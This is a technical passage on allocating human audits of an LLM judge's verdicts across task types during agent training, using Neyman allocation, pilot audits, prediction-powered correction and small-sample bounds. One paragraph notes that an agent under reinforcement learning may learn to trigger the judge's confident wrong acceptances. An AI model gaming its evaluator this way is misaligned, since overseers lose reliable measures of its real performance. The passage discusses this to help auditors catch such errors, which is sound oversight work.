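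The gain from Neyman allocation grows when the judge is almost perfect in some strata and unreliable in others. In an earlier variation on the example, the judge had an error rate of 40% on a fifth of the trajectories and 2.15% on the rest. Proportional allocation gives those two strata 120 and 480 audits, for a standard error of 1.04 points. Neyman allocation gives them 275 and 325, for a standard error of 0.87 points. Proportional allocation would need 42% more audits to reach the same standard error.

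Gains can also be large when auditors measure something other than yes-or-no errors. If they recorded the harm from each wrong verdict, for instance in hours of wasted training, a few strata might have standard deviations many times larger than the rest. Neyman's districts were like this because the number of workers could range from almost none to most of the population.

### Unequal costs

Checking a research report takes longer than checking whether a form was filled in correctly. Let $c_h$ be the cost of one audit in stratum $h$, and suppose the budget fixes the total cost instead of the number of audits. An audit in stratum $h$ lowers the variance by about $(W_hS_h/n_h)^2$, so each hour spent there lowers it by that amount divided by $c_h$. Making this gain equal across strata gives

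$$n_h \;\propto\; \frac{W_hS_h}{\sqrt{c_h}} .$$

Because of the square root, a type four times as expensive to audit gets half as many audits as it otherwise would. SAS's manual for its survey-sampling program, *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, gives the same formula and states that it also minimises the cost of reaching a chosen variance.

Suppose the auditors in the invented example have 300 hours. A coding audit takes 20 minutes, a web navigation or office audit 30 minutes, a database audit one hour and a research report audit two hours. The formula gives 603 audits in total, split into 244, 227, 102, 24 and 6 in the order of the table, with a standard error of 1.16 points. If the auditors ignored these times and kept the Neyman proportions, they would complete about 522 audits in 300 hours, and the standard error would be 1.21 points. Most of the time saved comes from auditing fewer research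 reports, since the Neyman proportions would have required 43 of these audits, taking 86 hours.

The time per audit should include reading the task and setting up its environment. If specialists have to do the database audits, their hours may be scarcer than other auditors' and would then need a separate budget.

### Small strata and whole numbers

The variance formula so far treats each stratum as unlimited. Auditing every trajectory in a stratum would leave no sampling error, and a **finite-population correction** accounts for this by multiplying each stratum's term by $1-n_h/N_h$, where $N_h$ is the number of trajectories in the stratum. Multiplying out gives

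$$\sum_h \frac{(W_hS_h)^2}{n_h} \;-\; \sum_h \frac{(W_hS_h)^2}{N_h} .$$

The second sum does not depend on the split, so the best split stays the same. (Strictly, $S_h$ should then use $N_h-1$ in its denominator, which makes almost no difference here.) In the invented example, the correction lowers the Neyman standard error only from 1.13 to 1.12 points. It matters more for a small type with many audits. With 120 of the 500 database trajectories audited, it lowers that type's standard error from 3.7 to 3.2 points.

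Neyman's formula can assign a stratum more audits than it has trajectories. Suppose a day of training produces 1,000 trajectories, and a simple rule flags 50 as suspicious. The judge is wrong on 25 of those and on one of the other 950. With 200 audits to allocate, the formula assigns about 90 to the flagged stratum. The auditors should check all 50 flagged trajectories and use the remaining 150 audits on the rest. If several strata remained, they would apply the formula again to those, and repeat if it assigned another stratum more audits than it had trajectories.

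Quotas also have to be whole numbers, and rounding the formula's answer does not always give the best ones. Wright (2014), in *A Simple Method of Exact Optimal Sample Allocation under Stratification*, describes a method that does, developed at the US Census Bureau. It starts by giving every stratum one audit. Each further audit goes to the stratum where it lowers the variance most, which is the one with the largest value of

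$$\frac{W_hS_h}{\sqrt{n_h(n_h+1)}} .$$

Choosing the best stratum for each successive audit gives the best final allocation because each additional audit in a stratum gains less than the one before. A choice that looks poor now therefore can't make a better one possible later, as it can in some other problems. The US government uses much the same procedure to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states.

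Wright gives an example with three strata and a sample of ten. The formula gives 4.70, 3.66 and 1.64 units. Rounding these to 5, 4 and 1 produces a variance of 97,013, while the exact method allocates 4, 4 and 2 and produces a variance of 94,610. That is only 2.5% lower, but rounding also leaves one stratum with a single unit, which is too few to estimate the variance there. In the five-type example, rounding gives the same quotas as the exact method. The exact method is more useful for designs with dozens of strata and a few audits in each, where rounding every quota up could also exceed the budget.

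To include minimums and maximums, the auditors start each stratum at its minimum instead of at one, and stop adding to it at its maximum. *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms* (2016) extends the approach to start from a required precision or a cost budget. If the allocation doesn't have to be in exact whole numbers, a single division gives the total number of audits needed for a required precision. In the example, a target standard error of one percentage point requires $T^2/0.01^2$, or about 762 audits.

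### Correcting the judge's average

Developers often want to know the true success rate on each task type as well as the judge error rate. The judge's acceptance rate across all 50,000 trajectories gives a rough estimate that has no sampling error but is biased. An estimate from audits alone is unbiased but has sampling error. **Prediction-powered inference** combines the two by using the audits only to estimate how far the judge's average is off.

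For trajectory $i$, let $f_i$ be the judge's verdict and $y_i$ the auditor's, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. The estimate is the judge's average over all trajectories plus the average of $y_i-f_i$ over the audited ones. For the judge in the earlier two-by-two table, the differences average +2 points (8% wrong rejections minus 6% wrong acceptances), so the corrected estimate centres on 62% instead of 60%.

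Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, apply the correction separately in each stratum. When the judge has scored everything, their estimate takes the form

$$\hat\theta=\sum_h W_h\Bigl[\bar f_h+\frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{i\in A_h}(y_i-f_i)\Bigr],$$

where $\bar f_h$ is the judge's acceptance rate in stratum $h$ and $A_h$ is the set of audited trajectories there. The judge may be too lenient on research reports and too strict on coding, and each stratum gets its own correction. Only the differences between human and judge add sampling error, so the best split gives each stratum audits in proportion to $W_h$ times the standard deviation of those differences. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, reach the same rule for essays that a machine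 scores and people spot-check. They also show that good strata for this purpose group together items on which the machine makes similar mistakes, even if the items' true scores differ widely.

A judge's differences take only three values: +1 for a wrong rejection, −1 for a wrong acceptance and 0 for a correct verdict. The square of a difference is 1 whenever the judge is wrong, so its average is the judge error rate $p_h$. Let $b_h$ be the net bias, which is the share of wrong rejections minus the share of wrong acceptances. The variance is then

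$$\operatorname{Var}(y-f)=p_h-b_h^2 .$$

The corresponding variance for plain judge errors is $p_h-p_h^2$. The two variances are equal if all the judge's errors go in one direction, because the net bias $b_h$ then equals the error rate or its negative. They differ most when the two kinds of error cancel and $b_h$ is zero. Even then, at an error rate of 10%, the standard deviation that accounts for direction is only about 5% larger.

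The auditors therefore don't have to choose between designing for success rates and designing for judge errors. If wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelled exactly in all five invented task types, the best split for the overall success rate would be 195, 237, 103, 56 and 9 audits. Getting there from the Neyman split for judge errors would mean moving only ten of the 600 audits.

The number of audits the correction saves depends on the judge. For the judge in the two-by-two table, the variance per audit is 0.236 if the auditors ignore its verdicts and 0.140 with the correction, so the corrected estimate needs about 59% as many audits. Fisch and colleagues add a weight $\lambda_h$ that multiplies the judge's verdicts in both parts of the formula, so that a weak judge has less influence. The best weight for this judge is 0.7, which lowers the variance to 0.118.

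If the auditors stratify by verdict, sampling acceptances and rejections separately in proportion to their numbers, the variance per audit is also 0.118 without any correction. Within each stratum, the judge's verdict is the same for every trajectory, so the correction cannot reduce the variance further. Liu and colleagues found something similar for scores on a continuous scale. Without strata based on the scores, a fitted correction reduced the squared error by 5% to 38% on human preference data. After they sorted the items into ten strata by score, even the best possible linear correction reduced it by only another 1% to 5%, a range that also covers their tests on question-answering systems.

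Neither version makes the estimate of the judge's error rate more precise, since the judge doesn't predict its own mistakes. A second judge could help, because its disagreements with the first would automatically flag possible mistakes by the first. It would help less if both made the same mistakes.

Stratified correction has worked well in tests that estimate quality rates. On machine-written summaries, Fisch and colleagues got the same precision from 300 human ratings with the judge as from 600 without it. Correction narrowed the confidence interval on the summaries by about 10% without stratification and about 20% with it. On a question-answering system, the figures were about 20% and 30%. In simulations where the judge was equally good across strata, stratifying neither helped nor hurt.

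*Stratified data*, a worked example from the open-source library Glide, uses invented data to show the danger of skipping human labels. The true rate of fabricated answers is 8.4%. An estimate from a judge's 4,400 verdicts alone is 3.9%, with a narrow 95% interval of 3.3% to 4.5% that excludes the true rate. Adding 400 human labels through the stratified correction raises the estimate to 7.0%, with an interval of 5.0% to 9.0% that includes the true rate. According to Glide, the correction makes the 400 labels as informative as 603.

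Splitting the human labels unevenly adds less than the correction does. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculated how many fewer human ratings an uneven split would need than a single sampling rate across two strata. When the judge could predict 80% of the variation in human ratings in one stratum and 10% in the other, the reduction was up to 12.9%. At 60% and 30%, it was barely more than 2%, which may not justify the risk of getting the split wrong.

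### What happened with real labels

The experiments that directly compare allocation rules use benchmarks where every answer already has a label. The researchers hide the labels, draw many partial audits under each rule, and measure how far the estimates fall from the known value. None of these experiments took place during a training run.

Choi and colleagues compared the allocation rules in simulated audits of answers to MMLU-Pro exam questions, stratified by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the root-mean-square error (the typical distance from the true accuracy) was 4.56 points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under ideal Neyman allocation. The researchers computed the ideal Neyman quotas from the true answers, so no practical method could be expected to beat them, yet the error was only 0.05 points lower than under proportional allocation.

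Equal allocation did badly because the model gave most of its answers with high confidence, so one or two strata held nearly all the answers but received no more labels than the sparse strata. Simple random sampling with 200 labels would have an error of about 2.8 points, much less than that of equal allocation. Equal allocation has the same problem in an audit with a few dominant task types and many tiny ones.

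Liu and colleagues tested a version of Neyman allocation that needs no human labels in advance. Their data covered 19 question-answering systems with 1,000 answers each, and included human labels showing whether the cited evidence supported each answer. An automatic judge gave every answer a score $s$ between 0 and 1. If the score is an accurate probability, the human label has a variance of $s(1-s)$, which is close to zero when the score is near 0 or 1. For each system, the researchers used these predicted variances and the spread of the scores to divide 250 labels among ten score strata.

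The score-based quotas reduced squared error for 13 of the 19 systems compared with proportional allocation, with changes ranging from a 49.5% decrease to a 71.7% increase. The largest decrease was for a system whose five lowest-scoring strata had no variation in the human labels. Proportional allocation placed half of its labels in those strata, where most of them added no information. The score-based quotas moved many of those labels to strata where the human labels varied.

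The largest rise came from the judge's overconfidence. In that system's highest-scoring stratum, the judge gave scores very close to 1, so the predicted variance was almost zero and the quota fell from 25 labels to 5. But people accepted only 77% of those answers. The stratum held 100 of the 1,000 answers, and cutting its labels to 5 increased its contribution to the variance more than sixfold. Moving those labels to other strata didn't reduce the variance enough to offset this increase.

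To check whether overconfidence was the cause, the researchers altered the scores. Pushing them closer to 0 and 1, so that 0.8 became 0.94, increased the squared error in 26 of 27 tests. Pulling them towards the middle, so that 0.8 became 0.67, reduced it in 20. A judge that is accurate on average can therefore still be a poor basis for allocating human audits if its remaining errors have high confidence scores.

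This failure is a particular worry in reinforcement learning, where the judge may be very confident in the wrong acceptances that an agent learns to trigger. Quotas based on the judge's confidence would then move audits away from the trajectories that most need them. Liu and colleagues' overconfident stratum shows how quickly the damage accumulates, although they did not test a judge that an agent was learning to exploit.

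Allocating labels to make averages more precise can also lead to worse choices. With 100 labels per system, quotas based on scores picked the wrong system as the best of the 19 in 14.2% of repetitions, compared with 10.1% for proportional allocation. Each system's quotas were designed to estimate that system's own average, but picking the best system depends on the differences between the leading systems. The same mismatch arises when auditors have to decide which task types they can trust the judge on.

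In the invented example, a wrong guess about one error rate can cancel the benefit of Neyman allocation. Suppose the auditors believe the judge's error rate on coding is 0.5% when it is really 4%, and have the other four rates right. They then give coding 94 audits instead of 204, and the standard error of the overall rate is 1.26 points, higher than the 1.21 points from simple random sampling.

A compromise is to set each quota halfway between the proportional and the Neyman number. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a paper published by Statistics Canada, proves that mixtures near the best one perform almost as well, so the exact proportions matter little. With correct error rates, the halfway split in the example has a standard error of 1.14 points and keeps about three quarters of the reduction in variance. With the wrong guess about coding, its standard error is 1.13 points instead of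 1.26. That is partly luck, because the halfway quota for coding, 191, is close to the ideal 204.

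## Using a pilot audit to learn where errors vary

Neyman's formula requires the standard deviation in each stratum, which depends on the error rate that the audit is supposed to measure. The usual solution is a **pilot audit**, a small first round used to decide how to allocate the remaining audits. A pilot uses part of the budget and gives noisy results, so it is worth running only if uneven quotas would improve precision enough to justify it, and in the invented example they improve it only slightly.

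### Two stages

The appendix to the exam-question study by Choi and colleagues sets out a standard version. The auditors draw a pilot of $m_h$ trajectories from each stratum, ten in that study, and count the judge errors $x_h$. They add one half to the count and one to the total, and then compute a standard deviation:

$$\tilde p_h=\frac{x_h+\tfrac12}{m_h+1},\qquad \tilde S_h=\sqrt{\tilde p_h(1-\tilde p_h)}.$$

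The remaining audits go to the strata in proportion to $(N_h-m_h)\,\tilde S_h$, where $N_h-m_h$ is the number of trajectories the pilot left unread.

The small additions, known as smoothing, matter most when a pilot finds no errors. In the invented example, the true error rate for coding is 4%, so ten coding audits have a 66% chance of finding no errors. The next table shows one plausible pilot and the two ways of dividing the other 550 audits.

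| Task type (invented) | Errors in 10 pilot audits | Second stage, unsmoothed | Second stage, smoothed | Total, smoothed | Ideal Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0 | 0 | 179 | 189 | 204 |
| Web navigation | 2 | 339 | 225 | 235 | 233 |
| Office documents | 1 | 135 | 98 | 108 | 104 |
| Research reports | 3 | 65 | 41 | 51 | 50 |
| Database administration | 2 | 11 | 7 | 17 | 9 |

Without smoothing, the estimated standard deviation for coding is zero, so the formula gives no further audits to coding, which makes up almost half of all trajectories. The estimated error rate for coding then stays at 0%. If the later audits of the other types find errors at the true rates, the overall estimate is about 7.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6.4% to 9.3%. The true rate is 9.72%. The interval is too narrow because coding appears to contribute no uncertainty.

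With smoothing, coding has an estimated error rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%, and the totals come close to the ideal. The close match is partly luck, because ten audits without an error always give 4.5%, whether the true rate is 0.1% or 10%, and a single error would have given 13.6%. After ten audits, the smoothed standard deviation always lies between 0.21 and 0.50, so no stratum can have a second-stage sampling rate more than 2.4 times another's. This limits the harm from a misleading pilot, but it also prevents the auditors from further reducing audits in a stratum where the judge is almost perfect.

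Another way to stabilize the estimates is to pool pilot evidence across strata. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) does this across tasks when estimating a model's average benchmark score from repeated attempts. Pooling suits strata that resemble each other, such as the verdict and length groups within one task type.

### How small pilots mislead

*On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) studies the problem for experiments with a treatment group and a control group, where the arithmetic is the same as for two strata of equal weight. It compares an even split with a plug-in rule, which is a Neyman split that treats the pilot's standard deviations as correct. With a pilot of 20 and normally distributed data, the plug-in rule did worse than the even split whenever the ratio of the two true standard deviations was between 0.70 and 1.43.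 With a pilot of 50, the range was 0.81 to 1.23. In the invented example, the standard deviations for web navigation and office documents have a ratio of 1.19, which is inside both ranges.

Variation in judge errors is harder to estimate than variation in normally distributed data. In Cai and Rafi's approximation, the width of the bad range depends on kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variance comes from rare, large deviations. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and about 23 for a yes-or-no error that occurs 4% of the time. If both strata had that error rate, the pilot would have to be about 11 times as large as with normal data to make the bad range equally narrow.

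With two groups, the best allocation can at most halve the variance of an even split, but a misleading pilot can increase it without limit. Cai and Rafi tried several ways of pulling the plug-in split back towards an even one. These reduced the losses when the two standard deviations were similar but gave up some of the gains when they differed.

Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, proposes a rule that departs from the default split only as far as the pilot justifies. The rule computes a confidence interval for each group's variance and chooses the split with the smallest worst-case loss across all values in those intervals. For two groups, this amounts to applying Neyman's formula to the midpoint of each standard deviation's interval. Suppose a pilot runs ten audits in each of two equally large strata and finds no errors in the first and two in the second. Ordinary 95% intervals for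 the error rates put the standard deviations between 0 and 0.46 in the first stratum and between 0.16 and 0.50 in the second. The midpoints are 0.23 and 0.33, so the strata get 41% and 59% of the remaining audits, compared with 0% and 100% under the plug-in rule.

The stratified version of this rule starts from proportional allocation. Yamin tested it on data modelled on a field experiment about job applications, stratified by gender. Proportional allocation had a variance 5.59% above the ideal. With a pilot of 30, the plug-in rule's variance was 72% above the ideal. Even with a pilot of 500, the plug-in rule captured only 31% of the small available gain, and Yamin's rule captured 47%.

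### Allocating one audit at a time

Auditors can also update the quotas after every audit, using Wright's rule that the next audit goes where it lowers the variance most. In a stratum with $n_h$ audits so far, one more lowers the variance of the estimated total number of errors by

$$\frac{N_h^2S_h^2}{n_h(n_h+1)}.$$

When the auditors have to estimate the variances as they go, the rule can stop sampling a stratum too early. If the first few audits in a stratum all agree, its estimated variance is zero, so the expected gain from another audit there is also zero, and the rule never assigns the further audits that would correct the estimate.

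Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, avoid this by replacing the estimated variance with a random draw from a range of plausible values. The idea comes from Thompson sampling, a method for choosing between options whose payoffs are uncertain. For each stratum, the algorithm combines the sample variance $s_h^2$ with a prior guess $s_0^2$ that counts as $\nu_0$ observations, and draws

$$\tilde\sigma_h^2=\frac{\nu_0s_0^2+(n_h-1)s_h^2}{\chi^2_{\nu_0+n_h-1}},$$

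where the denominator is a random number from a chi-squared distribution with $\nu_0+n_h-1$ degrees of freedom. It puts these draws into the formula for the gain, audits one trajectory from the stratum with the largest result, and repeats.

Suppose the auditors in the invented example continue from the pilot above with $s_0^2=0.1$ and $\nu_0=2$. For coding, where the true variance is 0.038, the typical draw is about 0.02, and one draw in twenty exceeds 0.044. Web navigation has a larger typical gain at first, but by the time it has about 19 audits, coding's typical gain is as large, and coding begins to get audits too. As audits accumulate, the draws settle around the true variances. Morikawa and colleagues prove that the shares of audits then converge to Neyman's.

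The tests used two synthetic populations with five strata each and CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled by a fixed text classifier. For CivilComments, the strata were five levels of classifier confidence, and the error rate fell from 31.2% in the least confident stratum to 2.1% in the most confident. The table gives each method's mean squared error divided by that of the ideal Neyman allocation, as a range over budgets from 100 to 2,000 labels.

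| Method | Synthetic scores | Synthetic yes-or-no errors | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 1.01–1.03 | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |
| Equal allocation | 1.36–1.42 | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
| Plug-in, two stages | 2.23–3.90 | 3.79–37.9 | 1.32–15.7 |
| Plug-in, one at a time | 1.69–2.37 | 4.66–78.8 | 1.79–33.6 |

(Ratios below 1 are simulation noise.) On CivilComments, both plug-in rules did worse relative to the ideal allocation as the budget grew. If a stratum receives no more labels after the pilot, its contribution to the error stays the same however many labels the others receive, while the error under the ideal allocation keeps falling. With 2,000 labels, the ideal allocation gave 703 to the least confident stratum and TS-Neyman gave it 695, but the one-at-a-time plug-in rule gave it 1,506.

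Larger pilots fixed the plug-in rule on continuous data. In one test, its ratio fell from 2.96 with two observations per stratum to 1.02 with five. Rare yes-or-no errors require far more than five observations per stratum, because at a 4% error rate even 30 audits have a 29% chance of finding no errors.

The comparison leaves out proportional allocation, which needs no pilot. Calculated from the error rates in the yes-or-no population, its ratio is about 1.14, the same as TS-Neyman's worst result. On the synthetic scores it would be about 1.18, so TS-Neyman has a clear advantage there. But TS-Neyman needs each audit result before it can choose the next trajectory, which is awkward when several auditors work in parallel and a single audit can take two hours.

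### Combining the pilot with later audits

After a two-stage audit, estimating a stratum's error rate by pooling all its audits can be biased, because the pilot's result affects how much weight the pilot gets. Suppose a stratum has an error rate of 10% and the auditors draw ten more trajectories if a ten-audit pilot finds no errors, but 90 more if it finds any. The pilot then makes up half of the final sample if it found no errors and a tenth if it found some. Low pilot results therefore count for more than high ones, and the pooled estimate averages 8.6%.

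Choi and colleagues remove the bias by using the pilot only for the trajectories it covered. If $\hat p_{2h}$ is the share of errors in the second-stage sample, the estimate is

$$\hat p_h=\frac{x_h+(N_h-m_h)\,\hat p_{2h}}{N_h}.$$

The second-stage sample is a random sample of the trajectories the pilot didn't audit, so it estimates their error rate without bias, whatever the sample's size. Liu and colleagues' Completion estimator applies that rate to those trajectories and counts each pilot audit only for itself. Its drawback is that it gives the pilot almost no weight when a stratum is large. For example, ten pilot audits of coding tasks represent only ten of 24,000 trajectories, and the second stage represents the rest.

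A pilot can use up enough audits to cancel its benefit. In the invented example, a 50-audit pilot leaves 550 audits. Even if the auditors then allocated those perfectly, Completion would have a standard error of 1.18 points, the same as with proportional allocation of all 600 and no pilot.

Liu and colleagues also tested a compromise, Composite, which takes a weighted average of the pilot's error rate and the Completion estimate. The estimate remains unbiased because the weights are fixed before the pilot. They chose the weights so that Composite equals the ordinary average whenever the final quotas are proportional. In their tests, where the pilot took a fifth of the budget, Completion had a squared error 19% higher than a single-stage audit under proportional quotas, and Composite had no extra error.

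Choosing individual trajectories because they look suspicious creates a more serious bias than pooling, whose bias shrinks as the second stage grows. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that the average of selectively chosen audits can stay biased however many there are. If auditors read a trajectory only when the judge seems unsure, they learn the error rate on uncertain cases and nothing about confident mistakes. The remedy is to give every trajectory a known chance of audit and divide each result by that chance.

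### What a pilot added for 19 systems

Liu and colleagues tested this approach on the same 19 question-answering systems as before, with 250 human labels per system. They spread the first 50 labels across strata in proportion to stratum size, as a pilot. To allocate the other 200, they used the pilot to estimate the standard deviation of the difference between human labels and automatic scores in each stratum. They used the square root of that standard deviation in the allocation rule to keep a small pilot from producing extreme quotas.

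The learned quotas reduced squared error, compared with proportional allocation without a pilot, for 14 of the 19 systems under pooling, one under Composite and none under Completion. In this study, pooling was more accurate than the unbiased estimators, although its bias reached 1.83 percentage points for one system.

Quotas based only on the automatic scores did even better. When the same 50 labels were allocated proportionally and the scores determined the rest, they beat proportional allocation for 17 systems, compared with 13 when the scores determined the allocation of all 250 labels. The proportional labels probably helped by limiting the damage where the scores were overconfident. The next table compares the learned quotas with these score-based quotas, using pooling throughout.

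| Quotas for the last 200 labels | Systems with lower squared error than score-based quotas | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based | – | 93.75–95.08% |
| Learned from the pilot | 0 of 19 | 75.24–91.22% |
| Halfway between learned and proportional | 8 of 19 | 92.17–94.02% |
| Halfway between learned and score-based | 17 of 19 | 88.09–93.54% |

The learned quotas did not beat the score-based quotas on any system, but averaging the two beat the score-based quotas on 17, with a median reduction in squared error of 7.4%. The pilot evidently provided some useful information that the scores lacked, but not enough to set quotas on its own. On human preference data, the averaged quotas beat the score-based ones in only one of eight tests.

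Coverage is the share of repeated audits in which the interval contains the true value. For the best-performing mixture, nominal 95% intervals had coverage of only 88.09% to 93.54%, depending on the system. Bias explains part of the shortfall. The rest comes from unreliable estimates of the standard error, which affect unbiased estimators too. Under Composite with learned quotas, the estimated variance was right on average, but its median was only 55% to 75% of the true variance, because many estimates were too small and a few were very large. Replacing the estimated variance with the true variance raised coverage from between 85% and 93% to between 94% and 95%.

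Liu and colleagues also tested a more elaborate method, which uses a pilot and the automatic scores to set each answer's chance of being labelled. It beat the uniform-sampling version of the same method on 18 of the 19 systems, but beat proportional allocation across score strata on only four. A pilot method can therefore look much better than it is if it isn't compared with simple stratification.

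### A minimum chance of audit

Ameur and colleagues give every trajectory its own probability of audit, with a lower limit. Let $\sigma(v)$ be the estimated standard deviation of the human verdict for trajectories with features $v$, such as length, task family and the judge's verdict. The probability of audit is

$$\varphi(v)=\min\{1,\ \max\{\varphi_{\min},\ \lambda\,\sigma(v)\}\},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the average to match the budget. The first wave audits at random to estimate $\sigma$, and the second wave applies the rule. Between the limits, this is Neyman allocation.

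The final estimate starts from a model's prediction of the human verdict for every trajectory. For each audited trajectory, it adds the prediction error divided by $\varphi(v)$. The result is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as the researchers assign trajectories to waves before any audit, decide each audit by an independent random draw, and keep second-wave results out of the predictions for the first wave. The minimum $\varphi_{\min}$ prevents a few results from dominating the estimate. In the invented example, the average chance of audit is 1.2%, so a typical audit has a weight of 83. A minimum of 0.4% caps the weight at 250. Without it, a trajectory with a 0.01% chance of audit would have a weight of 10,000.

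In 500 simulations, the two-wave rule improved only slightly on uniform auditing. Uniform auditing had a variance 1.077 times the ideal, while the two-wave rule's was 1.076 times the ideal with 20,000 trajectories, 1.038 with 100,000 and 1.018 with 500,000. The gain is negligible at 20,000 trajectories, and even at 500,000 the variance is only about 5% lower. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) proves a similar pattern for two-stage Neyman allocation in experiments. If the variances differ at all, this method beats uniform sampling, but only with a large enough sample.

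### Choosing an allocation rule

With a few hundred audits and no earlier human labels, proportional allocation is the sensible choice. It requires no pilot, the pooled average is unbiased, and ordinary confidence intervals are valid as long as each stratum has enough audits. Liu and colleagues also recommend starting with it, using strata based on the judge's scores.

Score-based quotas are reasonable when auditors have old human labels for similar work and can use them to check that the scores predict where the judge's errors vary. Setting quotas halfway between proportional and score-based limits the damage if the judge has become overconfident since the labels were collected.

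An earlier audit of the same training run is better than a new pilot because it requires no extra auditing. The auditors can smooth its error rates, use them to set quotas halfway between proportional and Neyman allocation, and estimate the current error rate from new audits alone. Leaving the old results out of the new average avoids the pooling bias. The old error rates may no longer hold after further training, which is another reason to go only halfway toward Neyman allocation.

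Whether a new pilot is worthwhile depends mainly on the total number of audits available. Yamin suggests a pilot of about $n^{2/3}$ observations for a total of $n$, which is 71 out of 600 or 464 out of 10,000. In the invented example, a perfect Neyman split lowers the variance by about 8% compared with proportional allocation, but a 71-audit pilot uses 12% of the audits. If the estimate makes almost no use of the pilot data, as under Completion, a pilot can improve on proportional allocation only when the total exceeds roughly 1,700 audits, even if it reveals the ideal quotas exactly. The case for a pilot is stronger if the auditors suspect a contrast as large as in the earlier variation on the example, where the error rates were 40% and about 2%. The variance could then fall by about 30%, and 71 audits would probably reveal such a large difference.

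If the auditors run a pilot, they can first use it to decide whether to depart from proportional allocation. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* traces this use of a pilot to work by Sukhatme and Tang in 1975. The auditors should depart from proportional allocation only if the pilot shows clear differences between strata. If the result needs a confidence interval, Composite or known audit probabilities are safer than pooling, and the auditors should first simulate the whole procedure on old, fully labelled data to see how often its intervals contain the true value.

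## Auditing rare task types

In the invented example, Neyman allocation gives database administration nine audits, which leaves a standard error of 13.3 percentage points on that type's error rate. With 120 audits, the standard error would be 3.7 points.

Without stratification, an audit can miss a rarer type completely. Suppose the run also contained a sixth type with 50 trajectories, or 0.1% of the total. Each randomly drawn audit has a 99.9% chance of covering a different type, so the probability that all 600 audits miss the sixth type is $0.999^{600}$, or about 55%.

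### What a clean sample can show

At database administration's true error rate of 20%, nine audits all find the judge correct about 13% of the time. The estimated error rate is then 0%, which nobody should believe, but the result still rules out very high rates. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean audits is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

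$$p_U = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Clean audits | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28.3% | 33.3% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The last column uses the "rule of three", a shortcut from medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, including for subgroups of patients such as an age band. Auditors would apply it to a task type in much the same way. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the exact formula because it works at any confidence level. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives a 99% bound, and a bound of 1% then requires 459 clean audits.

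The usual normal interval fails here because its width depends on the errors in the sample. With no errors, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval is 0% to 0%. With two errors in nine audits, it runs from −5% to 49%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small evaluations with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 items, nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. At a judge error rate of 4%, coverage with 100 audits would be about 91%.

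Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which uses the variance implied by each candidate error rate instead of the sample variance, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For two errors in nine audits, the Wilson interval is 6% to 55%. They consider the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which extends the calculation above to samples with errors, somewhat too wide. Auditors who want a guaranteed bound may still prefer it.

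The table's bounds assume an unlimited number of trajectories of each type. If auditors check 120 of the 500 database trajectories and find no errors, the full 500 could still plausibly contain up to 10 errors, so the upper bound on the error rate is 2.0% instead of 2.5%. The 2.0% bound applies only to the period the auditors sampled. For future database tasks, even 2.5% is too optimistic, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to share errors.

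Bounds on the false positive rate are weaker still, since only failed trajectories count towards it. If auditors find no errors in 60 trajectories, the upper bound on the error rate is 4.9%. But if the agent failed in only 24 of them, the upper bound on the false positive rate is 12%.

### Floors and compromise allocations

Neyman allocation can easily accommodate an audit floor. *Optimal Multi-way Decision Trees for Stratified Sampling in Online Controlled Experiments* (2026) sets a lower limit on each stratum's sample, and Wright's exact method can handle such limits. The right floor depends on what the auditors want to learn. Choi and colleagues required one audit per stratum, which is enough to keep the overall estimate unbiased, and Liu and colleagues required two, the fewest that allow a variance estimate. One or two audits are too few for a useful estimate of a single task type's error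 rate. With a floor of 60, the upper bound on the error rate is just under 5% for a type with no observed errors. If the auditors find 12 errors in 60 database audits, the Wilson interval is 12% to 32%.

The next table compares a floor with other ways of dividing the 600 audits. Like the earlier allocation table, it uses the true error rates and omits the finite-population correction.

| Allocation (invented example) | Coding | Web | Office | Research | Database | Standard error, database | Standard error, overall |
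|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 204 | 233 | 104 | 50 | 9 | 13.3 points | 1.13 points |
| Power, $q=\tfrac12$ | 221 | 165 | 124 | 61 | 29 | 7.4 | 1.17 |
| Neyman with floor of 60 | 181 | 206 | 93 | 60 | 60 | 5.2 | 1.18 |
| Precision targets | 171 | 194 | 87 | 84 | 64 | 5.0 | 1.20 |
| Halfway between equal and proportional | 204 | 150 | 108 | 75 | 63 | 5.0 | 1.22 |
| Neyman with floor of 100 | 140 | 160 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 4.0 | 1.28 |
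| Equal | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 3.7 | 1.39 |

A floor of 60 audits per task type cuts the database standard error by more than half and raises the overall standard error only from 1.13 to 1.18 points, the same as under proportional allocation. But it can take many hours. With the audit times assumed earlier (one hour for a database trajectory, two for a research report), the floors for these two task types alone would take 180 of the 300 hours.

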